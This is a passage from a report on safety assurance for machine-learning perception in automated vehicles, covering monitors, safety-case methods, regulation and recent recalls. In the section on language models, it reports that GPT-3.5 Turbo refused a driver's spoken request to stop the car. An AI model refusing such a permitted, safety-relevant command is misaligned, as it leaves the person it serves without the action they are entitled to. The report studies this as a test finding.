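The paper does not say whether the bootstrap draws pixels or whole images. Drawing whole images would largely solve the problem, because the program would then compare the new image's distance with the distances of other single images. If it flagged only images farther away than 99% of the training images, it would flag about 1% of ordinary images per colour.

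The evidence for SafeML is stronger when it evaluates many inputs together. In the simulated driving experiment by Farhad and colleagues, the inputs one model misclassified were on average about 4.5 times as far from the training data as those it classified correctly, and the difference grew with sample size. They also warn that setting the threshold too low causes too many false alarms.

Other monitors that examine only the image have rejected far more images than their settings suggested. Dario and colleagues' check for unusual runway images set limits on four image properties, each excluding roughly the most extreme 1% of the training data, but it rejected 19% of new images. Guerin and colleagues set an image-only monitor to reject 30% of its training images, and it rejected about 49% in their test. Some of the extra rejections were legitimate, because both tests included unusual images.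 Even so, a threshold of 0.01 is not evidence of a false alarm rate near 1%.

False alarms can disrupt a platoon, although Arshadizadeh and colleagues call unnecessary fallbacks non-disruptive. If a follower passes 20 signs an hour and the monitor flags 5% of correct readings, the follower falls back unnecessarily about once an hour. Each time, it has to widen its gap, which took 11 seconds in the earlier lorry example, and every vehicle behind it has to slow down too.

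None of this appears in the results because each run only enters fixed values into the network and calculates the probabilities once. No vehicle brakes and no gap changes, so the results cannot support the paper's conclusion that SafeML significantly improves the mitigation of high-risk situations. The paper does describe the study as an examination of the framework's potential rather than its real-time performance, and it includes plans for tests on real hardware.

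### A perception failure as a cause of its own

The most useful idea in the 2025 paper is to give classifier failure its own variable in the network, next to the variables for distance and detection quality. In the 2019 network, an unreliable speed limit could only appear as a missing certificate. With the separate variable, an assessor can see which other variables it influences, ask for evidence for each table entry and calculate the effect of a wrong entry. The idea does not depend on the exact probabilities or on SafeML, which engineers can replace with a better monitor without rebuilding the rest.

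Separating the causes of failure also lets the follower react more suitably. The follower needs a larger gap if the radio link fails, but if only the sign reading is doubtful, it could keep its gap and adopt the limit that the leader sends. The 2025 model still uses ACC for any classifier failure, but its structure would let the designers distinguish the two cases.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

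A team should first measure the monitor on its own. It would train the classifier and build SafeML's reference data from one set of signs, choose the threshold using another, and test on signs that appear in neither. Guérin and colleagues found that removing training images the network gets wrong produces better monitors, so the reference data should contain only images the classifier reads correctly. The test must include every sign on the chosen routes, including those the classifier misreads. The team would count each approach to a sign once and report the share of misreadings caught and the share of correct readings flagged, for each speed limit and each kind of weather.

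Measuring a false alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 correctly read signs, and measuring a catch rate of 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 misread signs. If the classifier misreads 2% of signs, the team needs roughly 3,100 signs in total to get enough misread ones, more than seven times the 421 in the GTSRB test set.

The team would next feed the classifier recordings of real approaches to traffic signs while a simulator calculates the motion of a leader and several followers, accounting for their brakes and radio delays. In some runs the leader would brake hard at a random moment, sometimes just after a follower has switched to ACC. The team would test each version of the system with the same signs, lost messages and braking.

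| Version | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| No monitor | How much harm the misreadings cause |
| Bayesian network with SafeML | How well the published design works |
| Same network, flags at random and equally often | Whether SafeML picks the right images or the platoon just drives more cautiously |
| Same network, graded confidence from the classifier | Whether a probability works better than a yes-or-no flag |
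| Rule of three lines with SafeML | Whether the network adds anything |
| Same network, flags on exactly the misread signs | The best that any monitor could achieve with this fallback |

The team should run each version that has a monitor twice, once with ACC as the fallback and once with a fallback in which the follower keeps its gap and adopts the lowest speed limit reported by the camera, the map or the leader.

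The three measures by Guerin and colleagues suit this experiment if the team applies them to whole drives. It would calculate safety gain and residual hazard from the number of collisions, the time spent with too short a gap and the distance driven above the true speed limit, and availability cost from the time outside CACC and the number of unnecessary braking manoeuvres. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of dangerous runs from 10% to 5%, the team would need about 435 runs of each version, or fewer if it compares matching runs directly.

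The team must fix the threshold and the probability tables before the test, using separate data. It should then raise and lower each table entry by a fifth and count how often the follower's action changes. If it changes often, the designers' estimates need better evidence before anyone relies on the network.

The published design would pass if it reduced harm more than random flags did with the same loss of availability. If the three-line rule did equally well, a manufacturer should prefer it because it is easier to check. If flagging exactly the misread signs helped but SafeML did not, the team would need a better monitor. If even flagging exactly those signs did not help, the team would need a different fallback.

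## Writing and judging the safety case

In a safety case, developers write down which danger each result addresses and what is missing, so that others can look for the weakest step in their reasoning. Without one, an assessor who receives error rates for fog, monitor thresholds and simulator runs has to work this out. ISO/PAS 8800 covers such arguments but leaves their content to each project.

### Drawing the argument

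Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Kelly proposed at the University of York in the 1990s. GSN has a small set of elements, shown here for a sign reader.

| Element | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The sign reader causes no unreasonable risk |
| Context | The conditions under which the claim applies | German motorways by day, one software version |
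| Strategy | The way the claim splits into smaller ones | Treat limits read too high and too low separately |
| Sub-goal | A smaller claim | The car adopts too high a limit at no more than one sign in 50,000 |
| Assumption | A statement the argument relies on without proof | The hazard analysis lists every dangerous misreading |
| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why one in 50,000 is strict enough |
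| Solution | Evidence | A test on 150,000 signs without an error |

The claims branch downwards into narrower ones until evidence supports each one. A small diamond marks a claim that still lacks support. Teams can start from a pattern, a ready-made argument with blanks for the details of their system. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, recommend patterns but warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

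A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument. For example, the notation allows a team to cite 99% accuracy on GTSRB as evidence for a claim about roads at night.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the York method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, has stages that a team works through while it develops a learned component. The method specifies which evidence to produce for the component and provides a GSN pattern for each stage.

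| Stage | What the team must produce, besides the argument for that stage |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that the vehicle's designers assign to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they match those from stage 1 |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification, separate development, internal test and verification data, a log of how the team made them, and validation results |
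| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of the development choices, and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that had no influence on training, and a log of the tests |
| 6. Deployment | Test results for the model inside the whole system, and a log of its erroneous behaviour |

If verification shows that the classifier fails in low sun, the team returns to the data or even to the requirements. AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its first pattern includes the explicit assumption that the designers assigned the right safety requirements, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to support that assumption.

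Paterson and colleagues work through the first two stages for a stop sign detector. The detector must correctly find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They translate all three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes drawn around signs. The model must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and partial cover.

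An assessor could question both steps. At 25 images a second, a 1% rate allows an average of one phantom sign every four seconds, which is acceptable only if the tracker removes nearly all such signs. The combined score also lets a detector offset missed signs by reporting fewer phantoms. Paterson and colleagues require the team to show that 0.90 is enough to meet all three original requirements, but testing those three directly would be simpler.

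### SMIRK, a complete published case

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in the simulator Pro-SiVIC. Its design follows PeVi, the warning system that behaved very differently in two simulators. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the system's software and images, along with all 34 items that AMLAS lists.

The operational design domain is very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

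A radar detects an object. If the car would reach it in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. A monitor then checks whether the detected figure resembles the training images, and a few simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the network detects a pedestrian and the result passes both checks, the car brakes at full force. The hazard analysis identified two dangers. The car could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something else, which the team calls ghost braking.

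All the images are artificial. Eight human figures each cross the road or walk along it in 616 ways, which makes 4,928 scenes. Another 100 scenes show a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder instead of a person. The team trained the detector on three of the figures and used two for internal tests. It kept the last three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, for verification by engineers who had not helped develop the model. This split prevents the leak between training and test images that makes many GTSRB results look too good.

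The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs pictures poorly when they differ from its training images, so a large error suggests an unusual object. When the team gave it the whole camera image, the background masked the difference between a person and a cone, so it now receives only the contents of the detector's box. The team switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

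The table gives the main results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

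The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, below the limit of 50. The software took at most 52 milliseconds per image, below the limit of 100. Without the monitor, SMIRK would have failed the requirement on false detections.

The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian, avoiding a collision in 23 of the 25 scenarios, and did not brake for any of the shapes. The outcomes were the same when the team randomly changed the numbers in each scenario by up to 10%.

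Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case does not cover people sitting or lying on the road, or deliberate attacks. In the system tests, every pedestrian had the same radar signature and the shapes had a simplified one, so the results might have been different with realistic radar.

The team's most useful lesson was that a simulator contains only what someone puts in it, so the detector saw almost nothing it could mistake for a pedestrian until the team added cylinders. The team also had trouble with the term "false positive". A detection counts as false if its box overlaps the true box by less than half, even though braking for that person would be right. Most of the false detections left after monitoring were of distant children.

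The safety case was large even for this one empty road. Industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most records of who had contributed what, which makes the case harder to audit.

### Attacking the case

An assessor should start by comparing each requirement with the test meant to support it. Under SMIRK's written requirement on successive misses, 99% of five-image runs must have no more than one miss, so only 1% may fail. The test used a limit of 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% of the runs failed, so SMIRK passed the test but did not meet the requirement as written. The conclusion of the verification was nevertheless that SMIRK met every requirement.

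The next step is to check the published results for each group of pedestrians, not just the averages. The monitor rejected 2,762 correct detections in the verification data, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 (92%) were pictures of the construction worker, probably because nobody in the training images was dressed like him. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as unusual, so one wrongly rejected frame could prevent braking for the rest of the approach. SMIRK braked in all eight system tests with the worker, but eight successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%.

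One of the two collisions also needs an explanation. The pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK braked, but the car still hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. There was about a second before impact, and full braking for most of that time would have slowed the car by several metres per second. The reported delay of zero covers only the time between the radar alert and the brake command, so it does not show whether the radar or the brakes reacted late.

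Unstated assumptions are harder to find. The 208,884 verification images show only three human figures, so applying the results to pedestrians in general assumes that other people look much like those three. An assessor can uncover such assumptions by asking, at every step, what else would have to be true for the evidence to support the claim.

A safety case can also become wrong after release without anyone changing it. If the authorities introduce a new sign design, the old test results remain correct, but they no longer represent the signs the car encounters. The assessor should therefore ask, for each assumption, which measurement from the road would show that it has failed.

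### Assurance 2.0 and counter-arguments

People who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, and they tend to collect evidence that supports this. Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, is meant to correct this bias by making the team record reasons its claims might be false. The team must answer each of these "defeaters" or openly accept it as a remaining risk (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*).

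For SMIRK, one claim might be that the monitor rarely rejects real pedestrians. A defeater would be that it rejects people wearing clothes that don't appear in the training images. The team would then have compared the pedestrian figures one by one and found the problem with the construction worker.

The method also allows only five kinds of step in an argument. A team can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim with an equivalent one, split a claim into parts, support it with a calculation or support it with evidence. Side claims explain why a step is valid. For example, if a team splits "the sign reader works in all permitted weather" into claims about sun, rain and fog, a side claim must state that the permitted weather includes nothing else.

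The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. That is a very high standard for a car on public roads, where new information arrives all the time. A team can also answer only the defeaters that somebody thinks of, so Chen and colleagues go through each phase of development under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This checklist can help a team notice a topic it forgot, but an outsider with a reason to find faults is probably a better source of defeaters.

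### Should confidence be a number?

The stop sign calculation described earlier estimates how often a classifier fails. Some researchers also want a number for how strongly an assessor should believe the whole argument. The assessor rates each piece of evidence and sets rules for combining the ratings, and a program then calculates the confidence in the top claim.

The combination rules strongly affect the overall confidence. If a claim depends on ten independent pieces of evidence all being sound, and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the confidence in the claim is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Published safety cases are much larger. The six examined in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) contained an average of 110 pieces of evidence. Multiplying 110 ratings of 99% gives only 33%. That would be too pessimistic for most cases,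 because some of the evidence overlaps and some claims have more than one source of support. But the assessor has to judge how much the evidence overlaps, and different judgements can produce very different results.

Supporters can reply that the assessor makes these judgements anyway, and that stating them as numbers at least makes them visible. Critics doubt that the methods are practical. Diemert and Weber quote an earlier review by Graydon and Holloway, who found no empirical evidence that the methods scale to large arguments.

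Diemert and Weber estimated the work for an argument with about 350 elements. The first method in the table uses a Bayesian network, with a probability for each piece of evidence. The second uses Dempster-Shafer theory, in which assessors give a verdict and separately state how sure they are. This separates "probably half true" from "no idea". The third, Certus, uses verbal levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain".

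| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, typical case | Hours, typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

Nobody timed an assessor. Diemert and Weber, who developed Certus, assumed that each rating of evidence takes five minutes and every other decision takes 30 seconds. On those assumptions Certus takes 13 hours, or about two working days, which is not much for a safety case that took months to write. The ratings account for about 11 of those hours, and for about 22 of the 26 hours that Dempster-Shafer takes. If each rating took an hour because the assessor had to read a test report, Certus would need about 134 hours.

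The confidence values seem most useful for comparing parts of the same argument. If doubling the doubt about the image labels halves the confidence in the top claim, the team knows to check the labels next. A rule that a car may go on sale at 95% confidence would be much harder to defend, because a small change in how the values are combined could move the result across that threshold.

### Building the argument from requirements

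People who write safety cases choose their own structure, which makes the cases hard to compare. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) propose ten requirements for that structure. They based these on the literature and their own experience, including work on driverless lorries with the manufacturer MAN.

Their structure centres on an argument about risk. One part of this argument covers the vehicle, including its hazards and its behaviour in known and unknown scenarios, and the other covers the organisation and its processes, such as staff training and what happens after release. The team argues that it followed the relevant standards separately from arguing that it obeyed the law, because it has to justify its choice of standards but has no choice about the law. Another part explains the system and its terms to outsiders. The last part describes how the team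 looked for weaknesses in its own argument, for example through independent reviews.

The structure makes it harder to forget a topic. Nobody has yet shown that assessors find more mistakes with it, and the researchers have not published the full argument they based it on.

In a follow-up, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report that many carmakers still write the safety argument at the end of development. The argument then tends to follow whatever evidence already exists, a bias they link to serious incidents in aviation. They want teams to start with a general template in the concept phase and adapt it as the design develops.

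Their example is a driverless lorry whose operational design domain excludes heavy snow. The template contains claims that the lorry measures the conditions correctly and recognises when it has left its domain. While adapting the template, the team notices that it lacks a claim that the lorry then performs a safe manoeuvre. The team adds the claim, plans a test and corrects the template for later projects. After release, the rate at which the lorry fails to recognise heavy snow shows whether the first claim still holds. If the rate is too high, the team may have to change the sensors or narrow the domain, and revise the argument to match.

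### When a language model interprets the scene

AMLAS assumes that the developers control the training, and Paterson and colleagues state that their work is not mainly about generative models. A carmaker that uses a general-purpose language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, usually buys it from an AI company. The carmaker can choose, instruct and test the model, but cannot control the training data.

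Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested what this means for a safety argument. They used Talk2Drive, open-source software that uses a language model to turn a driver's spoken request into a command for the car. They spoke 30 requests to each of four models and measured the time from speech to command. The last column gives the distance a car at 80 km/h covers during the longest delay.

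| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 103 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 101 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 116 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 105 s | 2.3 km |

GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist when asked to stop the car. In another test, the speech software transcribed a request to slow down and move right as empty text, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change lanes to the left.

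Feakins and colleagues then drew a GSN argument that the model would not cause dangerous delays in steering. They had to leave parts of it incomplete, including the claim that a monitor could catch the model's mistakes. The experiment made only 30 requests per model, enough to show that such failures happen but not how often. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the delays are out of date. A carmaker would still have to show that the longest delay is short enough, which is harder than showing that the average is.

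A vision-language model that reads signs would leave similar gaps in the evidence, although the experiment did not involve cameras. The first two stages of AMLAS would change little, because the car needs the same protection from a misread "30" whatever software reads the sign. The third and fourth stages would be largely impossible to complete without the AI company's data and training records. Verification would still be possible, but only with new recordings, because GTSRB is public and the model may well have been trained on its test images.

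Unlike the sign classifier, a language model can return any text, including a refusal, and its answer to the same image may vary between runs. The team would have to repeat each test and count unusable answers as well as wrong ones. It would also need to prevent the supplier from updating the model without the team noticing, since the test results apply only to the version tested.

A safety cage could handle some of this by falling back on the map whenever an answer is late or is not an existing speed limit. The team could then argue that delays and refusals are handled safely without knowing how the model works. But the cage would still accept an answer of "80" at a "30" sign if it arrived on time and the map did not contradict it. The team would need road data to show how rarely that happens.

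## Approval, field monitoring and recalls

Regulators, as well as the team that writes a safety case, have a say in whether it is good enough. In the European Union, a public authority decides before the first sale. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, and the regulator can act once they are on the road. The ISO standards discussed earlier are voluntary under both systems.

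### What a European authority examines

Under European type-approval, a manufacturer applies to the authority of one member state, and the others accept the resulting certificate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for vehicles that drive without supervision. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route between two hubs, as well as automated valet parking.

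The manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, the sensors and maps, how the vehicle detects and responds to objects, and what it does when something fails. The manufacturer must also give its acceptance criteria, explain how it chose its test scenarios and declare the vehicle free from unreasonable risks. The authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses these documents, the manufacturer's safety management and the credibility of its simulations. After approval, the manufacturer must report data from the road.

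Under the regulation, risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Missed and false detections count towards that risk, including those caused by fog or low sun. But the comparison applies to the whole vehicle, so it doesn't set a limit on how many signs the classifier may misread. The original text also left out a common data format for platoons that mix vehicle makes, because standardisation work was still under way.

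### The legal accuracy of speed limit detection

European law is more specific about speed limits when a person is driving. When a driver exceeds the limit, intelligent speed assistance warns them or makes the accelerator harder to press. All new cars in the EU have had to include it since July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the system's technical requirements and test procedures. Suppliers of digital maps usually say that, to pass, a system must identify the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance in a test drive on public urban roads, country roads and motorways.

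This requirement is much weaker than the earlier target of one false "80" in 50,000 "30" signs. On a drive of 300 kilometres, it allows 30 kilometres with a wrong limit. Ten school zones of 300 metres each make up 1% of that drive, so a car could get the limit wrong in all of them and still pass. The requirement is defensible for a system that the driver can override, but passing is poor evidence of safety for a car that sets its own speed.

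### The UN regulation on automated driving

Many countries outside the EU also use type-approval, under a United Nations agreement from 1958. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for common rules on automated driving systems, the hardware and software that carry out the whole driving task. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum placed identical rules under the 1958 agreement and another from 1998. Countries in the 1958 agreement will accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement, which has no provision for this.

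The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

According to UN News (2026), automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human driver's, and manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass or fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects regulatory documents. As with ISO/PAS 8800, the result of an assessment therefore depends heavily on the assessor's expertise.

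Experts are already working on gaps in the rules. In the autumn 2026 documents on GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom points to requirements that lack matching assessment provisions. Japan raises the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision. Investigators may be unable to tell whether such a model misread a sign or read it correctly but still drove too fast.

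### Self-certification and the Cybercab

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, does not approve new technology in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, as NHTSA explained in Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025).

Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla certified that it meets all the standards that apply to it. On the same day, the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of the process and data behind that certification. One of the audit's questions, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), is how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards do not apply to the car.

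The audit has produced no published findings. It concerns certification, and even a favourable result would not show that the car reads signs correctly. NHTSA is also preparing new guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

Self-certification gets new technology onto the road sooner, and the regulator does not have to judge evidence it may not understand. However, the public may be the first to encounter a serious error. Approval in advance reduces that risk but does not remove it, because the authority sees much the same test results as the manufacturer and neither can test every situation. Both systems therefore depend on field monitoring and recalls after release.

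### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved.

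By this account, the cars had detected the buses, and the cause was an error in prediction and planning. So the new release would have passed a test of the perception component alone.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December. There had been no collisions, but police had issued 12 citations related to the behaviour.

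Cars continued to pass school buses after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, describes a case from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

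The car's question suggests that the software was unsure about the signals, which would be a perception problem, but the car may ask such questions routinely. The human error is clear, and it is a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. The NTSB's preliminary report does not yet give a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had stopped their school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents reported in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when the recall fix was complete. The query will also look for the causes of these later incidents, which are still unknown. Waymo has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

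### Emergency scenes and the "edge case" defence

In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and fire engines. RTTNews (2026) reports that Morrison described a "clear pattern" and rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases". He named no companies in the letter and asked for proposed solutions by the end of the month.

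The letter is the regulator's assessment of many incidents, so it is more than an allegation, but it does not establish the cause of each one. The cars failed to react properly to flashing lights, cones, smoke and fire. If a car never detected the cones, the failure was in perception, whereas if it detected them but had no suitable plan, the failure was in planning. The published account does not give the number of incidents of each type.

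Morrison's rejection of the "edge case" defence is convincing, because an event that is rare for one car can be common for a fleet. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in three months of 2026, or roughly 550,000 miles a day. At that rate, the fleet would meet a once-in-a-million-miles situation about every two days, while a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it once in 83 years. Fire engines at work are also a known scenario, so developers can't treat them as unforeseeable.

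### Tesla robotaxis in school zones

A third case closely resembles this report's example of the misread "30" sign. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner linked to three videos, and the file lists four incidents, none with a crash or an injury. The petition concerns about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not yet opened a formal investigation. The agency has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open one.

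Even if the videos show speeding, they do not show its cause. The camera may have missed the sign, or the map may lack the school zone. Many US school limits apply only at certain times or while a light flashes, so the software may have read the number correctly but wrongly treated it as not in force. The planning software may also have driven above a correctly identified limit. This is realistic because Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Tesla promised that cars using its supervised system in Europe would exceed the limit by no more than 10%. The same article mentions tests in Belgium and Denmark in which that system had trouble reading and following speed limits.

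Investigators could answer much of this from the car's log. If the car drives at 30 miles per hour where the limit is 20, they need to know which limit the software had adopted. A limit of 30 points to a fault in the camera, the map or the rules for combining them, while 20 points to planning or speed control.

### Cases closer to perception

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving software can detect and respond to poor visibility. It has upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. It has not yet reached a finding.

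Waymo has recalled 3,871 driving systems because its cars could enter closed roadworks zones on motorways and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, the remedy will include software that detects when a car is in such a zone, so recognition is at least part of the problem. Waymo restricted motorway driving while it developed the remedy, which in effect narrowed the operational design domain.

A correct detection can also come too late to prevent harm. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo as saying that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour. Even if that is accurate, 17 miles per hour may have been too fast so close to a school with children about.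 NHTSA is examining the car's behaviour in school zones.

### What to log and when to investigate

For a sign reader, the team should log enough to follow an error from the image to the car's speed.

| Record | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Images of the approach, with each frame's reading and score | A missed sign from a misread one |
| Limit on the map and limit adopted | A camera error from a map error or a bad choice between them |
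| Monitor's decision and the fallback used | An undetected error from a poor response to a detected one |
| Target speed and actual speed | A perception error from a planning or control error |
| Questions to remote assistants and their answers | A software error from a human one |
| Software, map and monitor versions | An old weakness from one that an update introduced |

The car does not detect its own misreadings of signs, so the team needs other signals that suggest an error. These include disagreement between the camera and the map, a driver overriding the new speed, and a reading that differs from those of other cars at the same sign. Cars running the same software may all misread a new sign design in the same way, so people also have to check a random sample of the readings that these signals did not flag.

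More general warning signs, such as following distance and time to collision, are less useful here because a car that passes an empty school at 80 km/h can still have a normal following distance. In work for the UN group, European Commission experts tested both measures on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832 at separating crashes from normal driving.

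Before release, the team should set the trigger for a review. Suppose 1,000 cars each pass ten "30" signs a day. At the target of one false "80" in 50,000 signs, the fleet should produce about six false readings in 30 days. If the team starts a review at 12, a fleet exactly on target will trigger one by chance in about 2% of months. If the error rate triples, the chance of triggering a review in the first month is about 95%. A single false "80" during school hours should trigger a review immediately.

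### Retesting an updated model

The Waymo recall is a good argument for retesting the whole car after every update. The new release caused the feature for priority vehicles to fail around school buses, even though the feature itself had not changed.

After retraining a sign classifier, the team should run the old and new versions on the same signs and examine where their outputs differ. Suppose the old version misreads 200 of 10,000 signs and the new one 150. The new version might have corrected 90 errors and introduced 40 others. If ten of those 40 are "30" signs read as "80", the update could make the car more dangerous even though the classifier's overall accuracy has improved. The team also has to recheck the monitor, because a threshold chosen for the old classifier may not suit the new one.

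Next, the team runs the new version through the simulator scenarios and track tests, including ones that recreate every failure already seen on the road. The team can then run it silently in some cars, without letting it control their speed, and study where its output differs from the old version's. A gradual release also lets the team compare both versions on the same roads in the same weeks.

Type-approval complicates frequent updates. EU rules provide for an identifier for software that affects an approval, so that an authority can tell which version the approval covers. In a proposal to UN experts, the Netherlands suggested assessing how a manufacturer manages its AI development, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would let manufacturers correct errors sooner, but it would also mean trusting their internal checks to catch a release like Waymo's of August 2025.

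### When a recall is due

In the United States, a manufacturer has to recall vehicles when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. A recall doesn't require a crash, and Waymo recalled its software without one. The manufacturer has to file a recall even if a software update fixes the defect. Before Waymo filed its recall, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it also planned to file a recall. The recall put the defect, its cause and the remedy on public record, which NHTSA could check a year later.

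It can be hard to decide whether a pattern of errors amounts to a defect. Every Waymo car with the August release had the same flaw, and the company could remove it. That supports treating the flaw as a defect, even though a comparison with human drivers might have excused the behaviour. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January case. For a sign reader, random misreadings within the target error rate need not be a defect, but a new sign design that every car reads as "80" should lead to a recall even if nobody has been hurt.

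If the remedy is not ready, the manufacturer should first reduce exposure, for example by making its cars ignore any camera reading that raises the speed limit near a school.

### How many reports show that a fix worked

Waymo's 12 citations came within about 50 days. Suppose the company installs a fix and receives no further citations for *T* days, with the same amount of driving near school buses. If the fix left a fraction *f* of the old rate, the chance that all 12 citations would fall in the first period is

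(1 / (1 + *f* × *T* / 50))¹²

For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, which gives *T* ≈ 14.2 / *f*. The table also shows the time needed if one citation arrives after the fix.

| Claim about the fix | Time needed with no new citation | With one new citation |
|---|---|---|
| It lowered the rate at all | 14 days | 23 days |
| It removed at least 90% of cases | 142 days | 231 days |
| It removed at least 99% of cases | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |

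Two weeks without an incident thus show that the fix had some effect, but not that it solved the problem. The strength of the evidence depends on how many buses the cars meet, so a larger fleet shortens the wait.

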